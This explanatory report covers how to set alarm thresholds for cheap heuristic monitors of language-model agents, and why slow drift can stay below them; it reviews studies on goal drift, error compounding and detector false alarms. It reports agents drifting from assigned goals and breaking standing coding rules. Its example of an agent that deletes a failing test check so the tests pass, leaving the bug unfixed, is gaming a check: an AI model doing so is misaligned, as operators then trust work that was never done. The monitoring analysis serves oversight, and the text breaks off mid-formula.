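# Setting alarm thresholds for heuristic monitors of language-model agents, and why slow drift can pass beneath them

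## What is a heuristic monitor of an agent, and what does its alarm threshold do?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. A coding agent, for example, searches a repository, edits files and runs tests until the bug is fixed or a budget runs out. The operator, who deploys and configures the agent, can rarely read every step and often does not know whether the finished work is right. A heuristic monitor is a program that provides a partial check and takes little compute. It scores the agent's behaviour with fixed rules or simple statistics and raises an alarm when the score crosses a set level, called the alarm threshold. If the operator sets the threshold low, healthy work sets off alarms, but if it is high, an agent that gets slightly worse every week may stay under it for a long time.

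### One short session

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, define a step as one cycle of reasoning, action and observation, in which the model writes a thought, issues a tool call and receives the result. A session, also called a run, trace, trajectory or episode, is the whole sequence of steps for one task. In the invented session below, an agent repairs a date parser that mishandles leap years.

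| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read dates.py | Success |
| 2 | Run the tests | Error: the leap-year test fails |
| 3 | Edit dates.py | Success |
| 4 | Run the tests | Error: another test fails |
| 5 | Run the tests | Error: the same test fails |
| 6 | Edit leapyear.py | Success |
| 7 | Read leapyear.py | Success |
| 8 | Edit leapyear.py | Success |
| 9 | Edit dates.py | Success |
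| 10 | Run the tests | Success |

Telemetry is the observable record of such steps, including which tool the agent called, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and how much text came back. Real agents already export much of this. Cline, a coding agent, logs the tool name, success and duration of each call. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a similar export that omits tool arguments by default. Without them, the export shows that an edit succeeded but not which file the agent edited.

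### Three signals and one score

A small monitor for this session needs only three signals.

The first is the tool error rate, the share of calls that return an error. Here it is 3 in 10. Errors are common in coding work, and step 2 fails because the agent is running the tests to reproduce the bug. In a pilot on 30 Python bug fixes, Yang and colleagues counted an average of 8.66 failed calls per task for one model and 7.30 for another, among unassisted runs with at least one failure. The same two models still fixed about two thirds of the bugs. An error count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the usual count.

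The second signal is the share of calls that exactly repeat the previous call, with the same tool and the same arguments. Step 5 does this, so the share is 1 in 10. A single repeat is also weak evidence. Yang and colleagues found three exact repeats in one model's unassisted runs, and each time the agent did something different at the next step. They then made their tool wait for three identical calls in a row. A rule that compares neighbouring calls would miss longer loops. *CURA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a desktop computer, describes six failed runs that hit the step limit. Two were still making varied progress, but the other four were loops, and three of those returned to the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps.

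The third signal is the share of edits the agent makes to files it has not read. The agent makes four edits, and the one at step 6 comes before it has read leapyear.py, so the value is 1 in 4. Reading first is standard advice, and *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes it in its guidance for agents. The share can also change a lot in practice. ai-suka (2026), a personal site, restates a user's audit of Claude Code in which edits to unread files rose from 6.2% of all edits in early February to 33.7% in mid-March. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's own account does not verify every claim in that audit.

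Unread edits are hard to count because agents often read and write files through shell commands. *RepoMirage* (2026) uses rules to classify each command as edit, test, search or read, and counts a file as accessed only when its contents were shown to the agent. Such rules can miss edits. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) applied one published list of edit markers to 10,240 runs that had changed an existing Python file, and in 473 of them found commands that could have rewritten a changed file but matched none of the markers.

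To combine the three signals, the monitor needs a baseline, which is a record of healthy behaviour to compare them against. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of data for each agent. Suppose the baseline gives the averages and standard deviations below, where the standard deviation measures how much healthy sessions vary. For each signal, the monitor subtracts the average from the session's value and divides by the standard deviation, which puts all three signals on one scale.

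| Signal | This session | Baseline average | Standard deviation | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error rate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Repeated calls | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Unread edits | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

The score is the number the monitor computes from telemetry. Here it is the equally weighted average of the last column, (1.0 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.33. An operator who cared most about unread edits could give them more weight.

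The monitor raises an alarm on this session if the threshold is 1.2 but not if it is 1.5, even though the agent's behavior is the same. Since the agent did fix the bug, that alarm would be a false alarm, meaning an alarm on healthy work. A miss is degraded work that raises no alarm. Suppose the agent reads the test file, deletes the failing check, runs the tests once and stops. The bug is still there, but the score falls below zero because the agent made no errors, repeated nothing and edited no file it hadn't read.

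*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definitions of a monitor's two error rates. The miss rate is the share of bad cases the monitor misses, and the false alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that raise an alarm. Moving the threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) scored coding sessions by how much the agent cycled through the same states. With the threshold at 0.957, the monitor caught 11.3% of failures and raised no false alarms. At 0.750, it caught 85.2%, but about one alarm in seven was false.

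### Judges and recomputation

Two other kinds of monitor can be used instead of a heuristic one. The first gives the session to a second language model and asks it to judge the work. The second is a deterministic check, which recomputes part of the answer or tests it against a hard rule.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) measured 588 milliseconds per step for a model judge and under 0.01 milliseconds for a monitor that looks up a risk level in a table. The table caught 94.7% of violations and the judge 52.6%, and the table raised fewer false alarms. The accuracy comparison probably favors the table, because its inputs and the test labels come from much the same rules. Plain keyword matching was just as fast, but it caught only 44.7% of violations and raised alarms on more than half of the safe sessions.

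The types of failure each kind of monitor can detect matter more than its overall detection rate. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a statistical monitor on healthy sessions and compared it with a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge caught 54.8% of failures overall, including all 21 cases in which the agent had wandered from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted material had entered the agent's context. The monitor caught all of the corrupted cases in the same collection. A judge can assess meaning, which an error count cannot, and it needs no rules written for one agent's particular tools, but it requires a model call each time. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) adds that a judge's verdicts are unstable, so using one adds another source of randomness.

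Deterministic checks are precise where they apply. One of Dubey's checks recomputes the total an agent reports from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy sessions. On the same sessions, the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures from that set, so 120 later sessions give a fairer figure. In those, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. But the task must contain something to recompute, such as the total in a sales report. A bug fix has at best a test suite, which may not cover the bug.

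Heuristic monitors can run on almost any task, but they miss problems that leave the telemetry unchanged. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that halts the agent at the second tool error. When the researchers corrupted calls in ways that still ran normally, the monitor's error rule fired no more often on the corrupted runs (3.2%) than on uncorrupted runs of the same tasks (3.5%).

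Operators can also chain the methods. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a model judge looks at the recent actions only after a cheap rule flags a possible loop. The rule's threshold then determines how often the operator pays for the judge, and cases below the threshold never reach it.

### Abrupt failure, slow drift and two time scales

Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour over time. This report considers only unintended degradation, not agents that try to avoid being watched. Dhodapkar and Pishori, however, use "safety drift" to mean a series of individually safe actions that add up to a violation. A deliberate change to the prompt, tools, settings or model version can affect the same signals as drift even when nothing has gone wrong.

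The example monitor handles abrupt failure well. If the test runner breaks and 9 calls in 10 return errors, the error signal is 7 standard deviations above its baseline. The score is then at least 2.3 even if the other two signals are normal, so the alarm sounds in that session.

Suppose that unread edits climb from 10% to 34% over several weeks, roughly the level the Claude Code audit reported, while the other signals don't change. The third signal ends 2.4 standard deviations above its baseline, but averaging it with the others gives a score of only 0.8. The typical session therefore stays well under the alarm threshold of 1.5. Some sessions will cross the threshold by chance, and more will do so than before, but no single one reveals the change. AWS warns of this pattern, in which a large cumulative change never trips a fixed threshold. Dubey found something similar inside single sessions.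 The monitors caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five collections, but every monitor that scored the surprise of individual steps missed slow changes.

Those two cases belong to different time scales. Drift within one long session happens over tens or hundreds of steps, as when an agent gradually stops checking its own edits. The monitor has little data and must raise any alarm before the session ends. Drift across weeks of deployment can shift the average while every session still looks acceptable. There is plenty of data on this scale, but the tasks, the users and the software around the model may also change. Anthropic's coding tools declined on this longer scale in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a month-long investigation of user complaints, which the company traced to three separate changes.

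### Per step, per session or per week

A false alarm rate is meaningful only with its unit, such as per step or per session. Suppose a monitor checks every step of 50-step sessions and gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy steps. If steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy session would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. An operator with 200 healthy sessions a week would find about 79 of them flagged. In practice, false alarms cluster, so the share of sessions flagged would probably be lower, but still far above 1%.

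In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 recorded coding sessions through a monitor with eight fixed rules and a threshold of 0.7. With one second between actions, the score crossed the threshold in all 20 sessions. A trigger that fired on every action while the score was above the threshold produced more than 200 alarms, with a median of 18 per session, while one that fired only when the score rose past the threshold produced 20, one per session. In the median session, 52% of the actions matched none of the rules, so an alarm rate per action would also depend on whether the denominator includes those actions.

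Dubey avoids the confusion by taking the highest score in each healthy session and setting the threshold from those peaks, so a 5% false alarm rate means that 5% of healthy sessions set off an alarm. The operator with 200 sessions a week would get about ten false alarms a week. A 5% rate applied to a single weekly average would mean one false alarm every 20 weeks.

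## How well is slow degradation in agents documented?

A fixed threshold works best against sudden failures. Agents may instead get slightly worse for a long time before they fail. "Drift" is discussed often, but there is less evidence about which pattern agents follow than this discussion suggests.

Decline can take three shapes. In a step change, behaviour shifts suddenly and stays shifted. In a ramp, it moves in one direction by small amounts. In intermittent decline, bad stretches alternate with normal work. Averaging across runs can easily make one shape look like another. Suppose ten agents follow an instruction, and one abandons it for good at each step from 1 to 10. Every run contains one sudden change, yet the share of agents breaking the instruction climbs evenly from 10% to 100%. Many published curves are averages of this sort.

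### Goal drift in a simulated trading firm

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a fictional firm's portfolio. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, set a single goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies held. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. Each time step represented one trading quarter.

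The researchers tested the agents with outside pressure and with goal switching. In the pressure tests, agents received news of rivals' success, complaints from stakeholders and distracting technical questions. Once an agent had started buying the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the new strategy. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal. In the goal-switching tests, the researchers used the system prompt to tell the agent to pursue profit temporarily as a means of cutting emissions, and then to switch back. The temporary phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, and the researchers scored the 10 steps after it.

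The drift score is the share of the available budget that an agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal in an undisturbed baseline run, minus the same share in the test run. An agent that put 80% into those stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run scored 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. A separate inaction score measured how much of the final portfolio was still in stocks the agent should have sold.

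When the prompt simply stated the goal of profit, all four models drifted under pressure, with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 quarters. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything but its goal, reduced drift significantly in every case. Switching goals was harder for the agents, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on a temporary goal, with no outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift longest, and its purchases never drifted in 240 runs, some of which had temporary phases of about 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). But under pressure after the longest phase, it mostly failed to sell its old holdings, scoring 0.72 for inaction.

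These curves show little about the shape of the decline, because the purchase score is cumulative. An agent that spent the same budget every quarter, invested perfectly for ten quarters and then bought only the wrong stocks would score 0.09 at quarter 11, 0.50 at quarter 20 and 0.67 at quarter 30. The plotted line would suggest a gradual decline even though the agent's behavior changed all at once.

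Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, replaced the cumulative score with one based on the portfolio at each moment, so an agent's score can return to zero. Under the original pressure, the newer models they tested (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) all stayed at or close to zero for 30 steps. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, and only the two GPT-5 models returned reliably to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to order a queue of patients, most models recovered from the same kind of handover.

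One of their tests bears on whether behaviour changes gradually or abruptly. The researchers rewrote the system prompt partway through a run to give the agent the opposite goal. Some models adopted the new goal and others kept the old one, but agents in this test almost never followed a mixture of the two.

The clearest evidence of slow degradation comes from coding agents. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 coding requests in a row, in random order, along with a standing rule, such as favouring speed over repeated security checks. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. In one condition, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth request. But there were only ten runs, and each request was scored only as a violation or not, so ten sudden switches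 at different points would produce the same curve. The pressure may also have accumulated as the agent read more comments, in which case the rise would partly reflect persuasion.

The runs without pressure matter more for a monitor of unintended degradation. As those runs went on, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 more often broke a rule requiring them to write login credentials directly into the code, even though no comments opposed it. A model judge looking for deliberate violations did not confirm these cases, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule. That is closer to ordinary decline, and the three signals in the date-parser example would not detect it.

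### What a survival curve shows

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, recorded whether and when each run failed. They adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on children's patience. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take one marshmallow, which ended the run. Agents that waited to the end got two. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models, varying the persona in the prompt, whether agents saw each other's choices, and whether agents had to question themselves before deciding.

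A survival curve plots the share of runs that have not yet failed after each step. The hazard at each step, h, is the number of failures at that step divided by the number of runs still going. The share surviving to step t is (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ). A run that ends without failing counts as surviving through its last observed step.

The invented agents below each fail in 20 of 100 runs, so their average failure rate is the same.

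| Agent | When its 20 failures occur | Surviving after step 1 | After step 10 | After step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All at step 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | One at every step | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| C | Ten at step 1, ten at step 20 | 90% | 90% | 80% |

An operator could catch most of agent A's failures by checking the first step. Agent B needs watching throughout the run, and agent C looks safe in the middle but fails again at the end.

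The real models showed similar differences. 6.2% of runs failed at the first opportunity and 17.6% had failed by the end, so about a third of the failures came immediately. (The 17.6% appears to be an average over experimental conditions, as the raw count of 14,025 failures is 16.6% of all runs.) GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low risk of failure throughout. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-3.1, the risk was concentrated at the start. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second rise in risk in the last six steps, as one would expect if long sessions make an agent less consistent.

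Much of the failure came from the prompts. The odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult, and when the researchers removed the personas, nearly every agent waited. The pooled curve also mixes fragile and sturdy combinations of model and prompt. The fragile ones fail first, so the hazard can fall even if no individual agent becomes more reliable. A single bad choice also ended the run, so every failure was sudden by design. The study can therefore show the risk of failure rising late in a session, but not the quality of work slowly declining.

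### Errors that compound

Agents also do worse on longer tasks, even when their reliability per step stays the same. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At r = 0.95, that is 66% for 8 steps and 19% for 32. An operator would therefore see the success rate fall if users began to assign longer tasks.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested this formula on 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks with nine models. The formula fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success typically stayed high up to some task length and then collapsed. Only one task required agents to make their own tool calls, which they used to follow a hidden chain of links. On that task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 100% of runs at 2 and 4 steps, 87% at 8, and 13% at 16.

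The formula uses a constant error rate, but in the long runs average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Much of this fall may come from a growing number of runs that have already gone wrong, rather than from gradual decline within each run. Mittal found that the first error tended to come about a third of the way through and that agents rarely recovered from it. In a task such as editing a string, one wrong edit spoils every later answer, even if the agent carries out the later edits correctly. Mittal's measurements deserve more trust than the paper's forecasts for well-known benchmarks, which give 42% success at 8 steps from a per-step reliability of 0.61, even though 0.61^8 is only about 2%.

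*Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes a more visible failure, which it calls a meltdown, in which an agent that has been coherent but wrong starts to loop, contradict itself and invent tool outputs. A monitor is more likely to detect this than the earlier, coherent error, because looping changes the pattern of tool calls.

### The Agent Stability Index

All the experiments so far take place within single sessions. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) makes claims about much longer periods and proposes the Agent Stability Index for tracking multi-agent systems. The index combines twelve measures in four groups.

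| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose; the order of calls; the parameters they pass |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in output length; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

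Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. If C, T, I and B are the averages of the three measures in each group, in the order of the table, the index is

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B.

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The monitor computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Requiring three windows suppresses brief dips but adds some delay.

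Because of the weights, only a collapse in response consistency could trigger the alarm by itself. If the behavioural group falls to zero while the other groups stay perfect, the index is still 0.80. If tool use falls to zero instead, the index is exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. The same dilution kept the example monitor from detecting the rise in unread edits.

In Rath's simulation of 847 workflows over the equivalent of 3 to 18 months, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and its decline accelerated from 0.08 to 0.19 points per 50 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, based on correctness labels that the simulation itself generated. None of these figures comes from a deployed system, although the paper's limitations section could suggest otherwise by referring to data from "enterprise applications in financial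 services". The simulated decline depends on the simulation's assumptions, so its acceleration is a hypothesis about real agents. The index may still be useful as a list of things to measure.

### Which causes have been tested

The most common explanation for drift is the growing context, which is everything the model receives at a given step, including the session's history. One theory holds that the original instructions get buried as the context lengthens. Arike and colleagues tested the effect of distance from the instructions by replacing the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. In nearly every case, drift was much lower than after a real phase of the same length. Repeated tokens are probably easier to ignore than pages of plausible text, so the result is stronger evidence against distance alone than against burial in general.

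The content of the history seems to matter more. When Arike and colleagues cleared the context but kept the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer grew with the length of the temporary phase. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies, as if the agent were copying its own record. Most of the correlations between this test and the original results were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence only suggestive. The handover experiments by Menon and colleagues support the same explanation in newer models, because the drifted history in those experiments came from a different agent.

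Mittal found that success fell faster with task length when agents saw a shortened version of the history. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because clearing the context helps when it is full of behaviour the agent should stop copying but hurts when it contains intermediate results the agent still needs.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is a narrower test of changing inputs. It challenged correct answers from nine models with up to eight hostile follow-up messages. Abrupt changes from one message to the next sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer, but conversations with more total change had a lower risk. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. Selection could also explain the lower risk, because only conversations in which the model stays correct for several turns can accumulate much change. The test covers a few minutes of argument, not a gradual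 shift over months in what users ask for. Rath proposes that kind of shift as a cause of drift, alongside cluttered context and agents imitating their own outputs, but tests none of the three.

Changed serving means the provider alters the model or the software around it. None of these experiments varies the serving. The main evidence on its effects is Anthropic's account of the 2026 decline in its coding tools.

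### Step change, ramp or intermittent

Within a single session, the best-supported pattern is a step change followed by little or no recovery. Agents in the goal-reversal test followed one goal or the other, and Mittal's agents rarely got back on track after a first error. These results do not rule out a gradual build-up before the visible change. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, which proposes a drift detector for long dialogues, starts from the observation that conversations can move away from what the user wanted while each reply looks correct.

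Ramps are well documented in averages, such as the rising violations in the coding experiments, and to some extent in risk, as in the late rise for two of the eight marshmallow models. Evidence of a smooth ramp within individual runs is weak, mainly because few researchers have published results that would show one. Intermittent failure is common in the sense that the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next under the same conditions. Menon and colleagues saw large differences between runs after a handover, and more volatile behaviour in the emergency room than in the trading firm. None of these experiments covers bad spells that come and go over days or weeks.

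The causes of decline within a session do not easily explain a steady decline over weeks, because a new session normally starts with a fresh context. Something else would have to persist or change between sessions, such as stored notes, an increasingly messy codebase, the mix of tasks or the provider's software. The weekly average can also worsen steadily without any session declining slowly. If the share of sessions that break rises steadily from 5% to 15% over ten weeks, the average worsens by about one percentage point a week, while each session still looks either normal or broken.

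## How does a threshold trade false alarms against missed degradation?

If a few sessions in a hundred degrade while the rest look normal, any threshold for telling them apart will misclassify some sessions. The false alarm rate is the fraction of healthy sessions that the monitor flags. The miss rate is the fraction of degraded sessions that it fails to flag, and the detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate. None of these rates depends on how common degradation is, which matters when degradation is rare.

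### Moving the threshold

Suppose a monitor's scores for healthy sessions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for degraded sessions follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 2. The curves overlap, so some healthy sessions score higher than some degraded ones. At any threshold, the false alarm rate is the fraction of healthy sessions that score above it, and the miss rate is the fraction of degraded sessions that score below it.

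| Alarm threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 cuts false alarms to a seventh, but the monitor then misses half of the degraded sessions instead of a sixth.

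The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. At one end the threshold is so high that no session raises an alarm, and at the other it is so low that every session does. A monitor that flags sessions at random traces the diagonal between those ends, because it flags healthy and degraded sessions equally often. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded session scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for random flagging and about 0.92 in this example.

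Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its ROC curve. To lower both error rates at once, the operator needs a different curve, and therefore signals that better separate degraded sessions from healthy ones. The curve also depends on how bad the degradation is. If degraded sessions had a mean score of 0.5 instead of 2, the AUROC would be 0.64, and a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would detect only about 3% of degraded sessions.

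### Trade-offs in tested monitors

Dhodapkar and Pishori's risk table estimates the probability that an agent will soon commit a violation, such as leaking data. They varied its alarm threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 and found the best region between about 0.4 and 0.5, where detection was above 90% and the false alarm rate below 15%. The table detected 94.7% of 38 violating sessions and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe ones (11.8%, 95% confidence interval 5% to 27%). The keyword monitor flagged 55.9% of safe sessions and a smaller share of violating ones, though the samples are too small to distinguish this from random flagging. It often reacted only when the agent called the dangerous tool, which was too late.

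The risk table's good result may have little to do with what the agents did, because nearly all the violations came from two of the four task types, data handling and communication. Across all 357 sessions in the study, an operator who flagged only those two types, without looking at any tool calls, would have caught 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and raised false alarms on 20 of 171 safe sessions (11.7%).

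AutoMonitor-Bench shows a similar trade-off between monitors. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as judges of misbehaviour and found a correlation of −0.54 between their miss rates and false alarm rates, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. This correlation compares different models rather than one monitor at different thresholds, and it is moderate enough that some models were worse than others on both counts. When the judges had to quote evidence, they missed fewer safety and permission violations, but their false alarm rates rose sharply. After training on examples of flattery and bias, one small model missed little in almost every category but flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless cases.

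*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether newer models could recognise agent decisions that a user ought to hear about, using 50 samples that warranted disclosure and 50 that did not from each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the samples that warranted disclosure but also 88% of those that did not, so its detection rate alone would be misleading. On another, when GLM-5.3 used the paper's evidence-grounded method, its detection rate rose from 70% to 80% and its false-alarm rate fell from 24% to 16%, a combination that no change of threshold could have produced.

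### When degraded sessions are rare

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions a week and 10 of them are degraded. The monitor detects 90% of degraded sessions and raises false alarms on 1% of healthy ones. That is a strong monitor, since the two bell curves would have to be 3.6 standard deviations apart instead of 2. Each week it raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990 healthy sessions), so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

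The share of alarms that are right is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of sessions that are degraded, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Perfect detection would raise the precision in this example only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping detection at 90% would raise it to 47%. If 100 sessions were degraded instead of 10, the original monitor's precision would be 48%, so an alarm is more likely to be correct in a week with more degraded sessions.

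Published tests rarely reflect such low base rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of monitors that read agents' tool calls and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then built detectors for agents hijacked through text hidden in tool results. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision at the chosen threshold would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, the share of degraded sessions in the example above, precision would fall to 0.4%.

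Precision also depended on the kind of harmless sessions the detector monitored. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should therefore expect more false alarms than a test on routine tasks suggests.

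*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that predict unethical actions, sets a minimum standard for usefulness. When 8% of cases are bad, a monitor must catch at least 75% of them, and at least 70% of its alarms must be right. A monitor that catches 75% of bad cases can meet this standard with a false alarm rate of 2.8%. If only 0.1% of cases were bad, it would need a rate of about 0.03% to keep 70% of its alarms right.

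Snowflake, a data-platform company, has published results from running a detector on its own staff's use of agents. The detector is designed to flag people who direct agents towards cyber misuse. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions and confirmed misuse in 21 (3.4%). They classed 2 more as candidates, left 26 unresolved and judged 561 to be authorised work, such as security reviews and permission checks. Even if all 28 open cases were real, 92% of the alarms would have been false. The data are the vendor's own and cover misuse rather than drift. Reviewers looked only at flagged sessions, so these data don't show how much misuse the detector missed.

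Snowflake describes a two-stage detector in which an inexpensive model screens agent runs and a stronger one examines the suspicious ones, taking into account what the user was authorised to do. In a trial on about 12,000 runs by engineering staff, it flagged three people, and further analysis confirmed one case. That ratio of one in three is not comparable with 21 in 610, because it counts people instead of sessions.

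### Repeated looks

In the example with 10,000 sessions, the monitor checks each session once. To find slow drift, a monitor usually has to check the same agent repeatedly, for example through a daily average, so false alarms accumulate over days as they do over the steps of a session. If the false alarm rate is 1% per day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% over 30 days and 97% over a year. Watching more signals also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 14 independent signals and a 5% false alarm rate for each, at least one would raise a false alarm on 51% of healthy days.

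False alarms cluster, so they usually affect somewhat fewer episodes than they would if tool calls were independent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a false alarm rate of 5% per call would flag about 69% of episodes under independence, but the detector flagged 59%.

The average run length, which is the mean number of looks until an alarm, expresses the same risk as a waiting time. If looks at a healthy agent are independent and each has a false alarm rate of α, the first false alarm comes at look n with probability (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹α, so the average run length is 1/α. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, applies this to charts that raise an alarm when a measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. In a healthy process, a measurement does so with probability 0.0027, so the average run length is about 370. That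 is about one false alarm a year with daily looks, or one every seven years with weekly looks.

The wait for a false alarm varies widely around this average. At the same setting, the chance of a false alarm is 10% within the first 39 looks and 50% within 257. The formula fails when windows overlap. If a monitor recomputes a seven-day average every day, each value shares six days of data with the one before, so a false alarm on Monday makes another on Tuesday more likely.

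In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, an ICLR workshop paper, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of continuous monitoring using records of people's age, work and income, not agent telemetry. Each day, five detectors compared a random batch of records with a fixed reference set. One simulation contained no drift, so every alarm in it was false.

The population stability index, a common industry measure, sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share of the values with its share in the reference. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

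| Records per daily batch | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0.0 |

With 50 records, each bin holds about five, so chance variation in the shares is enough to push the index over the threshold. An operator who copied the 0.2 threshold from a busy agent to one with 50 sessions a day could get the same false alarms.

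The study's other false alarm results are less reliable. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised false alarms on at most 0.4 days in 30. At its 5% setting, testing even a single feature should produce about 1.5, so something in the setup probably made the test raise unusually few alarms. Singh also concludes that a stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of features, substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without the adjustment.

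### Choosing a threshold from costs

Once an operator can put a price on each kind of mistake, the best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. For one week,

expected cost = (healthy sessions × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) + (degraded sessions × miss rate × cost of a miss).

The cost of a miss here is how much more it costs to miss a degraded session than to catch it. The table below applies the formula to the strong monitor above, with 9,990 healthy and 10 degraded sessions a week, whose mean scores are 3.6 standard deviations apart. Reviewing a false alarm costs $10.

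| Alarm threshold | False alarms a week | Misses a week | Weekly cost if a miss costs $100 | Weekly cost if a miss costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 227 | 0.5 | $2,330 | $2,820 |
| 2.5 | 62 | 1.4 | $760 | $1,980 |
| 3.0 | 13 | 2.7 | $410 | $2,880 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 4.6 | $480 | $4,620 |

The cheapest threshold is the point at which lowering it slightly would add as much cost in false alarms as it saved in misses. For two bell curves of equal width, with means 0 and d, that point is

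threshold = d/2 + ln(R)/d,

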